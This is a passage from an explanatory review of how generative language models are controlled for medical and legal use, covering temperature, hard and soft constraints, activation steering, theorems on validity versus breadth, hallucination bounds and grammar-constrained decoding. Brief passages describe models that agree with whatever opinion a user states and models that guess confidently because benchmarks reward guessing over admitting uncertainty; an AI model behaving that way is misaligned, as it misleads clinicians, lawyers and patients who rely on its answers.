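# Controlling generative AI in medicine and law: consistent, checkable output and creative variety

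## What it means to control a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material after training on a large body of examples. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text and can answer the same request in many different ways. This variety helps a novelist looking for plot ideas, but not a pharmacist checking a dose or a lawyer who needs the citation of a real case. Controllability is how reliably a model's output meets requirements set in advance. A requirement may concern form, such as a length limit or a fixed set of fields, or content, such as leaving out any drug to which the patient is allergic.

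### How a language model writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate rule then picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model continues "So long and thanks for" with a probability of .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that". If the rule draws "all", it becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Two runs of the same model can therefore diverge at an early word and produce different texts.

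Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw. The model first gives each token i a raw score z_i, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Chapter 11 · Sampling*, an online tutorial, gives the formula with temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

We can see the effect by keeping only the three most likely words in the textbook example and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one.

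| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 33.5% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 47.8% | 35.9% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 35.3% | 23.8% |

At temperature 1, "all" is about three times as likely as "your". At 0.5 it is nearly nine times as likely, and at 2 it is less than twice as likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word, although in practice even a setting of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Temperature never changes the ranking of the words, so if the most likely next token is the wrong digit of a dose, lowering the temperature makes the model produce that error more often.

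In their lecture notes *Text Generation*, Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) warn that sharply peaked distributions lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text. Their sample at temperature 3, which flattens the distribution, begins with a professor on her phone and becomes incoherent within two sentences.

Some current models no longer offer a temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic removed with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests and warns that some values return an error. A hospital or law firm that builds on such a model has to control the output in other ways.

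### Four properties that come apart

Calling a model "reliable" can mean at least four different things. Validity means that every output is acceptable. Consistency means that the same request, or an equivalent one, always gets an equivalent answer. Verifiability is whether someone can confirm that an output is correct without relying on the model, and how much effort that takes. Diversity is how much a model's answers to one request differ in content, not only in wording.

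Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg once a week, but a hundred nurses ask a model for the dose and all get the answer 10 mg once a day. The answers are perfectly consistent, have no diversity, and are all invalid. Their verifiability is high, because anyone with the drug's label can find the mistake in a minute. A tester who only compared the answers with one another would not find it.

Suppose ten patients ask the same model why they must take a drug weekly. One answer might explain how the drug moves through the body, another might compare the tablet to a slow-release fertiliser, and a third might use a calendar. If all ten answers are correct, the output is both valid and diverse. Whether it is also consistent depends on what counts as equivalent. If all ten tell the patient to take one tablet every Monday, they agree on the point that affects safety.

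How hard a statement is to verify depends mostly on what kind of statement it is. A clerk can look up whether a court case exists. A lawyer has to do some reading to judge whether the case supports the argument, and it may take a year to find out whether a prognosis was right. Developers can make checking easier, for instance by attaching the source passage to each claim.

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on, so it is a failure of validity. In mode collapse, a model produces only a narrow part of the range of acceptable outputs. It can be valid and consistent but still useless for brainstorming. Creativity requires output that is both new and good for its purpose. Diversity is necessary for creativity but not sufficient, because varied outputs can still be bad for their purpose.

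### Hard and soft constraints

A constraint is a requirement on the output. In their survey *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, Gârbacea and Mei (2022) distinguish it from a condition, which is a testable statement about the input. In translation, the source sentence is a condition, and a rule that the translation must include a certain technical term is a constraint. They group constraints by what they govern: particular words, format, meaning, syntax, or usefulness (which includes factual accuracy).

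Their other distinction, between hard and soft constraints, matters more for medicine and law. A hard constraint is a yes-or-no test that rules out every output that fails it. A soft constraint only pushes the output towards the requirement. Gârbacea and Mei warn that some soft constraints are likely to get lost during generation, especially when there are several loosely related ones.

Terms for control vary between papers. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, August 2024) uses "hard control" for requirements on structure and vocabulary and "soft control" for sentiment, style, topic and safety. These categories depend on what the requirement is about, so an instruction to stay under 200 words counts as hard control even if the model ignores it. For a dose or a citation, it is more useful to distinguish controls that make violations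 impossible from those that only make them less likely.

### Six points of control

Liang and colleagues divide the methods into two stages. During training, developers can build a new model, fine-tune an existing one on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a reward signal. During use, they can change the prompt, alter the model's internal states, or change how it chooses tokens. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit that IBM Research described in March 2026, similarly lists four "control surfaces": the input, the model's weights or architecture, its internal state, and the decoding process that turns probabilities into text. Neither scheme has a separate category for retrieved documents or for checks on the finished text. Medical and legal tools rely heavily on both, so a working list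 needs six points: training, instructions, internal activations, retrieved documents, decoding and checks afterwards.

Training, instructions, activations and retrieved documents all affect the scores that enter the softmax formula. The exponential of any finite score is greater than zero, so these methods give soft constraints, which can make a forbidden token very unlikely but can never exclude it.

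Training changes the model's weights and so affects every later answer. It includes alignment training, the stage after general training that shapes behaviour, often using human or AI preferences. Instructions don't change the weights. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) describes a prompt that "instructs or otherwise encourages" the model to meet a constraint, and "encourages" is accurate because the model may not comply. Retrieval fetches documents, such as a drug label or a judgment, and adds them to the model's input. The model can then base its answer on them, but retrieval doesn't ensure that it will.

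Activation steering changes the numbers inside the network while it runs. In one common version, which the IBM toolkit includes, developers collect pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, average the difference in the model's internal states, and add or subtract that average during generation. Miehling and colleagues use it to make a small Llama model less likely to agree with whatever opinion the user states.

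Decoding methods can impose soft or hard constraints. Some use a second model to make, say, a positive tone more likely, which is a soft constraint. Constrained decoding imposes a hard one by blocking, at each step, every token that would break a formal rule such as a grammar. *ChopChop* (2025) gives two tests for constrained decoding. A method is sound if every string it produces satisfies the constraint, and complete if every string that satisfies the constraint keeps a probability above zero. Soundness is validity with respect to the rule. Completeness protects diversity only weakly, because a string's probability can be above zero but too small for the string to appear in practice.

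Developers can already buy models with this kind of guarantee. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes two ways to make output match a prescribed schema in JSON, a common data format. The guarantee covers only the format, so a prescription record can match the schema and still contain the wrong dose. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) extends hard constraints to models that do not write strictly from left to right. It warns that the method could also produce malicious database queries with correct syntax.

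Checks on the finished text come last. A verifier is a program, model or person that judges an output and is separate from the model that wrote it. If the verifier applies an exact test and the system withholds whatever fails, the constraint is hard for everything the user sees, though sometimes the user sees nothing. If the verifier is a fallible model, the constraint is soft. The point at which a requirement is enforced can also change. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 does not offer schema-matching output to organisations that manage their own encryption keys, so Anthropic advises them to validate the output in their own code.

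### How soft is soft control?

Instructions are the easiest of these methods to apply and, on the evidence so far, among the better ones. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, gave three small open models targets at three levels of detail. A broad target was to express personal autonomy, and the narrowest was to include the exact word "self-authored". A grading model scored the answers from 0 to 4 on meeting the target, following the user's request and fluency, and the researchers combined the three scores. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, plain instructions averaged 3.10 and stayed near 3 at every level. Activation steering with a simple averaged difference fell from 2.76 on the broad targets to 0.07 on the narrow ones, and a trained version fell from 2.94 to 1.72. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer the partial explanation that a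 prompt affects some tokens strongly and others barely at all, a pattern that popular steering methods do not reproduce. Their own method, which imitates this pattern, narrows the gap.

A score of 3 out of 4 is respectable for tone but would be alarming for drug doses. Developers can't simply strengthen the control, either. When Miehling and colleagues strengthened a method that directs a model's attention to its instructions, the model followed the instructions better up to a point, after which it followed them less well and the quality of its output fell.

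Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, ask whether a model is controllable in the first place, and borrow their definitions from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. An output is reachable from a given opening text if some sequence of prompts leads to it. The model is controllable over a set of outputs if all of them are reachable from every opening. It is calibrated if the result tracks the request. Nobody can try every prompt, so they sample, and they prove how many samples are enough. The chance of missing an outcome of probability p in m independent tries is (1 − p)^m. To see all of N possible outcomes that have at least that probability, with confidence 1 − δ, a tester needs

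m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

If each of ten possible outcomes has at least a 5% chance of occurring, 104 samples are enough to see all of them at least once with 95% confidence. If the outcomes can be as rare as one in a thousand, it takes about 5,300 samples, so a hundred good answers prove little about rare errors. The guarantee no longer holds if the prompts or the scoring method change.

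In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked small models for stories at a chosen level of formality between 0 and 1, and after each attempt told the model how far off it was. Without worked examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, two were. Larger models did better, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, where random output would miss by 0.33. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The distinction between being able to reach a target and reaching it on request applies to any model.

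Published scores for control methods should also be discounted somewhat. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, re-tested 12 systems on the same data with the same measures, and most did worse than their developers had reported. The systems are old, since the literature search dates from September 2023, but the problem of each team choosing its own measures remains. The study's diversity measure counts unique sequences of words, so ten rewordings of one idea would score well.

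### What medicine and law ask of a text

The general surveys contain little about medicine or law. Liang and colleagues mention them mainly as fields that need a professional style. In *Text Generation*, the newest broad review, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) cover 257 papers up to December 2025 and deliberately exclude work that applies text generation within another field, giving medicine as an example.

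In a medical text, the drug, dose, unit, allergies and what the patient reported must be correct and consistent. An error in any of them can injure someone, and a clinician must be able to trace each one to the chart or the drug label. Two nurses who ask the same question about the same patient should get the same dose. Good care also needs variety. A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain wants a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A model that always named only the most common cause would be consistent and usually right, but it would miss rare causes that can be fatal. Explanations have to vary as well. A twelve-year-old and a retired engineer who both have diabetes need different words and examples, but each needs an insulin instruction that is exactly right for them.

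In a legal text, the cited case must exist, the quotation must match the judgment, and the ruling must still be good law in the court concerned. Opponents and judges have every reason to check, so lawyers deal with verification daily. But there is no single correct brief. Lawyers routinely argue in the alternative, for example, that there was no contract, that if there was, the client did not break it, and that if the client did, the loss was small. They also have to work out the other side's strongest case. A model that returned the same safe argument every time would be little help with this work, though a model that returned five original arguments based on a made-up case would be worse.

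## Theorems on whether a model can be both valid and varied

An experiment can show how well a particular model meets a target, but not whether a better model could do what this one can't. Since 2024, a group of theoretical computer scientists has studied that question by replacing the language model with a learner in a simple mathematical game. Each output is either acceptable or not, and the learner has to work out from examples which ones are acceptable. The researchers ask whether the learner can produce only acceptable outputs (validity) and still cover the acceptable outputs widely (breadth). Breadth is related to diversity but simpler, because it measures how much of the acceptable set the learner can produce and counts two wordings of the same idea as two outputs.

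### A game without feedback

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced the game. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all true statements about a subject. The learner has a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An opponent secretly picks one candidate, the target K, and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string of K eventually appears. After each one, the learner must produce a string that belongs to K and that the opponent has not yet shown. Nobody tells the learner whether it succeeded. The learner wins if it makes no mistakes from some step onwards.

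In an older version of the game, the learner had to identify K from the list. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this is impossible in general, even for simple families of languages, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow it. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can produce new valid strings for every countable list.

Producing new members of the target is easier than naming it. For example, suppose every candidate is an endless sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers, and the opponent shows 10 and 14. The learner can't tell whether the spacing is 4, 2 or 1. But every candidate that contains 10 and 14 also contains 18, 22, 26 and so on, so the learner can continue for ever without knowing the target.

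Other lists have no such safe overlap, and for them Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a subtler method. At each step the learner discards every candidate that lacks a string already shown. A surviving candidate is "critical" if it lies wholly inside every surviving candidate before it on the list, so each critical candidate contains the next. K eventually becomes critical and stays so, because only finitely many candidates come before it, and any of them that does not contain all of K lacks some string that the opponent must show at some point. Once the learner has looked far enough down the list to include K, the innermost critical candidate it has found is either K or a part of K, so any new string from it is valid.

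The method loses breadth because the learner never finds out which of the nested candidates is K, and so has to keep moving to smaller ones. Suppose K is all the whole numbers, and the list also contains every set made up of a finite batch of numbers plus the multiples of some large number. Whatever numbers the opponent has shown so far, some very sparse set of this kind contains them all. The learner may end up choosing from the multiples of a thousand, later from the multiples of a million, and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early phase, when the learner still produces output outside K, to hallucination, and compare the later loss of breadth to mode collapse. They left open whether every valid method must narrow in this way.

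### Why positive examples are not enough

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that validity does conflict with full breadth. Their examples are random draws from K instead of an opponent's choices, which is closer to how developers train models. Full breadth then means that, as the number of examples grows, the generator's possible outputs come to match the unseen part of K exactly. They proved that a very large class of generators cannot achieve this for any list on which naming K is impossible. Most lists of interest are of this kind. The class contains every program that writes one token at a time, including today's language models. One can compute whether such a program could ever produce a given string. If its possible outputs matched K exactly, comparing them with the candidates would therefore identify K, contradicting the assumption.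 Valid generation without breadth remains possible, and the chance of error falls exponentially as the examples accumulate.

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a small example in which the valid outputs are either all whole numbers or all whole numbers except one. We can think of the numbers as drug combinations, of which at most one is unsafe. If a learner has seen a million safe combinations but not number 7, then 7 may be unsafe or may just not have come up yet. Any finite sample leaves some numbers unseen, so the learner can never rule out that one of them is unsafe.

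The opponent can exploit this by showing 2, 3, 4 and so on while holding back 1. If the learner always keeps 1 among its possible outputs, the opponent never shows it, the target is "all except 1", and the learner never becomes valid. So the learner has to drop 1 at some point. The opponent then shows 1 and holds back the next unseen number until the learner drops that one, and so on. Over the whole game the opponent shows every number, so the target is "all whole numbers", yet the learner has repeatedly left out a valid number.

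A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), shows that a list allows full breadth exactly when it meets Angluin's condition. Under this condition, each candidate L must have a finite "tell-tale" set of strings such that no other candidate containing those strings lies wholly inside L. In the example, "all whole numbers" has no tell-tale set, because for any finite set of numbers there is an i outside the set, and "all except i" contains the set but lies wholly inside "all whole numbers".

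### What a negative example adds

A single labelled negative example solves the puzzle. If the learner is told that 7 is unsafe, only one candidate fits, and the learner can safely produce every other number. If no number is unsafe, the learner never receives such a label, and treating everything as safe until told otherwise is right from the start. The same policy fails when the learner sees only positive examples, because it would not be told about an unsafe number even if there were one.

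Gold proved the general version in 1967. Suppose the opponent labels every possible string, one at a time, as inside or outside K, and the learner always guesses the first candidate on the list that fits all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of K differs from K on some string, and the label on that string eventually eliminates the candidate. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so the learner eventually guesses K and never changes its guess. Positive examples alone can't eliminate a candidate that contains all of K and more, because that candidate contains every one of them. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that a learner given both positive and negative examples can achieve validity and full breadth together for every countable list.

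They see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback after the first, general stage. The analogy is loose because a rater who prefers one answer to another has not declared the other invalid. Raters also see only a tiny share of the possible outputs, whereas Gold's learner eventually gets a correct label for every string. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) reviews the variants of the game and concludes that extra information helps to the extent that it can supply a negative example where the learner is uncertain. Feedback that only marks obviously bad answers would therefore do little for borderline ones.

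Some variants let the learner ask whether a particular string belongs to K. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), a paper on noise, loss and feedback that shares its main title with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's, proves that unlimited questions of this kind make valid generation possible for some lists where positive examples alone are not enough. These lists are uncountable, because positive examples are always enough for countable ones. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) describes a list on which a learner can generate validly without asking any questions, but cannot certify its output even if it can ask questions.

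### How much breadth survives

Researchers have since studied how much breadth a valid learner can achieve from positive examples alone. One requirement, weaker than full breadth, lets the learner miss a finite number of valid strings. In the drug example, the learner can leave out the smallest number it has not yet seen and offer all the rest. If 7 is the unsafe number, the learner eventually sees 1 to 6 and from then on always leaves out 7. If every number is safe, it always leaves out one safe number, though not always the same one.

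Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this weaker breadth is possible for more lists than full breadth is. It is still impossible for regular languages, a family far simpler than human language. If the generator must eventually stop changing, the weaker breadth is exactly as hard as full breadth. In the drug example, any fixed set of outputs that misses only finitely many numbers must include some numbers the learner has not seen, and one of those could be the unsafe one. Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, so the result for generators that stop changing is probably more relevant.

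Kleinberg and Wei were more optimistic in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). They allowed the learner to miss infinitely many strings and asked what share it covers. If O is the set of strings the learner ever produces, and k₁, k₂, k₃ … are the strings of K in a fixed order, the lower density of O is

lim inf (n → ∞) |O ∩ {k₁, …, kₙ}| / n

Lower density is the lowest level to which the learner's share of the first n strings of the target language K keeps returning as n grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method can have a lower density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei found a method that always reaches at least 1/8, and *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised this to 1/2. No method can guarantee more, because the opponent can show about half the strings before the learner gets to them. Even a learner that knew K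 could not guarantee more than half, so by this measure requiring validity does not reduce the breadth a learner can guarantee. If the opponent shows only a part of K with density α, the learner still covers at least α/2.

But there can be large gaps even when the average is good. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, give the example of the whole numbers with a run removed at each power of two, from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k. Only about 200 of the first million numbers are missing and the density is 1, but the missing runs grow longer without limit. Kleinberg and Wei therefore measured breadth over every large region instead of counting from the start of a list. This matters because language models represent texts as points in space, with similar texts close together, so an empty region means a whole family of related answers is missing. They proved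 that for some countable lists, every learner that eventually becomes valid must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. For simpler lists, the guarantee of one half still holds in the one-dimensional version.

This result applies most directly to differential diagnosis, where a model could cover half of all valid answers and still omit an entire group of rare diseases. But the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that any existing model has such a gap.

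*Representative Language Generation* (2025) instead requires the outputs to represent groups of strings in the right proportions. A generator can achieve this in the limit under certain assumptions, but no generator can always do so with only finitely many membership checks at each step.

Another option is to allow some errors. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) shows that validity and breadth become incompatible again when the learner has to produce strings in good time, not just eventually. Allowing occasional hallucinations makes breadth possible, and the learner can make them rare but cannot eliminate them. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of error rate and density there is a list that allows that combination and nothing stricter. It leaves open when a learner can gain breadth by making more errors, so it gives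 no general rule for trading one against the other.

### Rare facts and rewards for guessing

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start from probabilities instead of sets. A model is calibrated, roughly, if statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text equally often. They show that a calibrated model will produce false statements about rare, arbitrary facts, even if its training text contains no errors.

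Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are facts that appear only once. So many one-off facts suggest that there are many more that the sample missed. A standard statistical estimate, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next statement would be a new fact at about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20% of its birthday statements to facts it has not seen. But nothing in the text reveals a stranger's birthday, so nearly all of those statements will be wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues summarise the bound as

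hallucination rate ≥ R − M − 1/√n

where R is the share of facts that appear exactly once, M is the model's miscalibration and n is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model in the birthday example, this gives 0.20 − 0 − 0.03, or about 17%.

The bound doesn't explain errors about facts that the training text repeats many times, such as the standard dose of a common drug or the name of a leading case. It applies better to facts that appear only once, such as the docket number of an obscure ruling. Under the bound, a model can also avoid errors by being badly calibrated, for example by declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only the first stage of training.

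Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after later training because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing, and any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right. They recommend changing the scoring of the leading benchmarks, since extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh them.

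*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. The scoring rule it proposes gives too much credit for abstaining. A model that abstains with confidence p would score 1 − λ(1 − p), with λ between 0 and 1. This is never less than p, the average score for answering, so a model that always abstained would do at least as well as one that answered.

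### Is there a fixed price for creativity?

Mohsin and colleagues also propose an explicit trade-off between accuracy and creativity. If A measures a model's factual accuracy and C its creativity, they write

A + α·C = κ

where κ is the model's total capacity and α is the weight of creativity relative to accuracy. Small changes then obey dA = −α·dC, so any gain in creativity costs accuracy. They conclude that no single model configuration is best for all tasks, and that a "do-everything" model will do worse at both.

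They assume this trade-off and do not prove it. They introduce the equation as a "natural framework" without deriving it, and get the second formula by differentiating the first. If κ can grow, for instance because a developer trains a better model, accuracy and creativity can rise together.

They also use α in two ways. In the equation, it is a property of the model: how much accuracy is lost for each unit of creativity gained. But when they assign medicine a low α because accuracy matters more there, α becomes a preference of the user. If we call that preference w instead, the user wants to maximise A + w·C, which equals κ + (w − α)·C under the equation. The best choice is then no creativity if w is less than α, and as much as possible if w is greater. The equation therefore implies that almost nobody should want a mixture, but a doctor who wants a differential diagnosis needs a mixture,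 because the list should be both accurate and wide.

Mohsin and colleagues' main evidence is that low temperatures give accurate but repetitive text, while high temperatures give varied text with more errors. This describes the effect of one setting on a given model. They also describe an exception: sampling unlikely words leads to fabrication when a model lacks knowledge, but adds variety without making the text less correct when many continuations are equally acceptable, as in fiction. It is reasonable to draw the weaker conclusion that one fixed temperature is unlikely to suit both stating a drug dose and writing a short story. But the same model could do both if the developer changed the instructions, documents and checks to suit the request.

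*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) is more careful. Its theorems give conditions under which a trade-off arises, and in its example models the trade-off disappears when the relevant condition doesn't hold. The paper explicitly says it has not shown that all creativity is factual error. Measurements of the trade-off also vary. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) report a consistent trade-off under a narrow definition of creativity, while *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) finds that some methods of reducing hallucination increase the generation of varied ideas and others decrease it.

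### What changes when someone can check the answer

The impossibility theorems are easy to overinterpret. Mohsin and colleagues prove that for any list of models that a computer could generate, there is a set of "true" answers on which every model makes a mistake. The proof constructs these answers by making the true answer to question i the opposite of model i's answer. Drug labels aren't written to contradict models, and a program that looks up doses in a fixed table of 2,000 drugs can be right about all of them. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns an unlimited range of questions.

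The positive theorems about success "in the limit" guarantee that mistakes eventually stop, but not how soon. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) shows that a list of possible rules can allow success in the limit and still give no control over the number of mistakes in any fixed period. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a stronger result for finite lists. For each one, there is a number of examples, known in advance, after which the learner can produce valid strings for ever. A hospital can't rely on a guarantee without knowing when the mistakes will stop, but the stronger result might apply to a narrow task with a short list of possible rules.

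The most important limit for medicine and law is that the learner in the basic game has to infer the valid set from positive examples. It can check whether a string belongs to a particular candidate, but not whether it belongs to K. In a regulated task, someone can often check directly whether an output meets some of the requirements for being acceptable. In the drug example, suppose a pharmacist's database lists the unsafe combination. The generator can then propose any number, and a program can check each proposal against the database and withhold the unsafe one. The result is valid and has full breadth, and the learner never has to work out which candidate is the target.

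Real databases can be used to check whether a case exists or a dose is within the permitted range, but not whether the ruling supports the argument or the drug suits the patient. For those last two questions, a model still has to learn from examples what an acceptable answer is, so the theorems apply again.

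## Experiments on forcing output into a fixed format

A program can check the form of a text, such as whether a prescription record has the right fields. Constrained decoding applies that check as the model generates text. Developers use it to make models fill in forms, write database queries and pass instructions to other software. Researchers agree that it controls the form of the output, but since 2024 they have disputed whether it makes the content worse.

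### How constrained decoding works

Suppose a hospital wants every prescription as a JSON record with three fields: a drug name, a numeric dose in milligrams, and a frequency of either "daily" or "weekly". The developer writes these rules as a schema, and software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of formal rules that determines which strings are allowed.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, describe two components that keep track of where the text stands in the grammar. The lexer groups characters into units such as numbers, field names and quotation marks. The parser follows how the units nest, and keeps a stack, which is a running list of the brackets and fields that are still open. For each new token, the decoder then goes through four steps:

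1. It uses the lexer and the parser to find the allowed tokens. A token is allowed if at least one complete valid text could still follow it.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This step is masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. It draws a token from the new probabilities, adds it to the text and updates the lexer and the parser.

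If p(t | x) is the model's probability for token t after the text x, and A(x) is the set of allowed tokens, each allowed token ends up with the probability

q(t | x) = p(t | x) / Σ_{u ∈ A(x)} p(u | x)

Suppose a model is filling in the frequency field of a record. It gives "weekly" a probability of 0.5, "daily" 0.2, and "once", as the start of "once a week", 0.3. The decoder blocks "once" and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.7, which raises "weekly" to about 0.71 and "daily" to about 0.29. If the drug should be taken weekly, the correct word has become more likely, but so has "daily", which would be a dangerous error.

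The method needs the model's probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) pointed out that it worked with any model that writes token by token, except those behind services such as OpenAI's, which did not give access to these probabilities. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now all offer modes in which they do the masking themselves.

A common objection to forcing output into a fixed format used to be that it was slow. At each step, a naive decoder calls the parser once for every token in the vocabulary, which has 262,000 tokens in Google's Gemma 3. Li and colleagues work out in advance which parser stacks permit which tokens, so their decoder looks at the stack only once per step. This makes the mask of permitted tokens up to 30 times faster to compute for JSON and up to 700 times faster for programming languages. Verma (2026),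 in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, expected a JSON constraint to at least halve the speed of two open models, but on current software it slowed them by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27.

### Why masking changes which valid answer comes out

Masking checks only whether a valid ending is possible, not how likely the model was to reach one. Suppose a field for the length of a treatment in days accepts only a whole number, and a patient needs seven days. The model starts the field with "1" in 60% of cases and with "7" in 40%. After "1", it would nearly always write "week", with only a 10% chance of closing the field, which would leave a treatment of one day. After "7", it would have a 90% chance of closing the field and a 10% chance of adding "days".

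If we let the model write freely a hundred times and keep only the valid fields, we get 6 with "1" and 36 with "7", so "1" makes up 6/42, or 14%. This is exact conditioning, which limits the model's own distribution to valid outputs. Masking instead allows both "1" and "7" as first tokens, so "1" keeps its 60%. The decoder blocks "week" only after the model has written "1", when it is too late to record seven days.

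| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Share under masking | Share under exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% | 14% |
| "7" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 40% | 86% |

A temperature near zero makes this worse, because the masked model then starts with "1" every time.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general formula. Let h(x) be the probability that the model, writing freely from the text x, ends with a valid output. Exact conditioning gives each next token t the probability

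p(t | x) · h(xt) / h(x)

In the example, h is 0.42 at the start, 0.1 after "1" and 0.9 after "7", so the probability of "1" is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.42, or about 14%. Masking does not use h.

The distortion can also reduce diversity. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, use a grammar for strings of five binary digits that accepts 00000 and all sixteen strings that begin with 1. A model that assigns every string the same probability should produce each of the 17 valid ones equally often. With masking, half of its outputs begin with 0 and must therefore be 00000. This decoder is complete, since every valid string can still appear, but it produces a kind of mode collapse that the model itself did not have.

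Exact conditioning is rarely practical, because computing h requires adding up the probabilities of all valid endings, and there are usually far too many to list. The simplest way to avoid this sum is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and a program discards invalid outputs. This reproduces the exact distribution. It would take about 2.4 attempts per valid field in the treatment example, but about a thousand if only one output in a thousand is valid.

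Other methods estimate the correction. ASAp, a method from 2024, records the dead ends it meets and steers later samples away from them. Ctrl-G, also from 2024, trains a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model and uses the simpler model to compute the chance of a valid ending. Ctrl-G can't handle grammars with unlimited nesting, such as that of the database language SQL. Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, uses information the decoder already has. They let the model write 1,000 free outputs for a grammar, label each as valid or invalid, and train a small classifier to predict from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token whether the output will end up valid. During generation, they multiply each allowed token's probability by that prediction. In the treatment example, perfect predictions would give "1" and "7" their exact weights, 0.06 and 0.36.

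SHIM was tested with Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 14 grammars for logical formulas. The simpler of its two main versions came at least as close to the exact distribution as masking on 12 of the 14, and took 2.5 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It also did better than masking on three of four database queries. The test was small, and it measured closeness to the model's own probabilities, which may favor wrong answers.

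*GrammarRL* (2026) changes the model instead of the decoder. It trains the model with the mask on, rewards it for the finished output, and penalizes it for drifting too far from the original model. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal the correction methods share: if one valid output is twice as likely as another without the constraint, it should still be twice as likely with it.

### Does a fixed format make answers worse?

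Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the dispute with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which compared free text with JSON and other formats. They tested five models on school maths problems and simple puzzles, and stricter formats generally led to lower scores. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names, one cause was that GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning. The results went the other way on classification. On DDXPlus, a test in which the model picks a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode clearly improved the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Tam and colleagues suggest that a short list of permitted answers reduces errors in choosing one.

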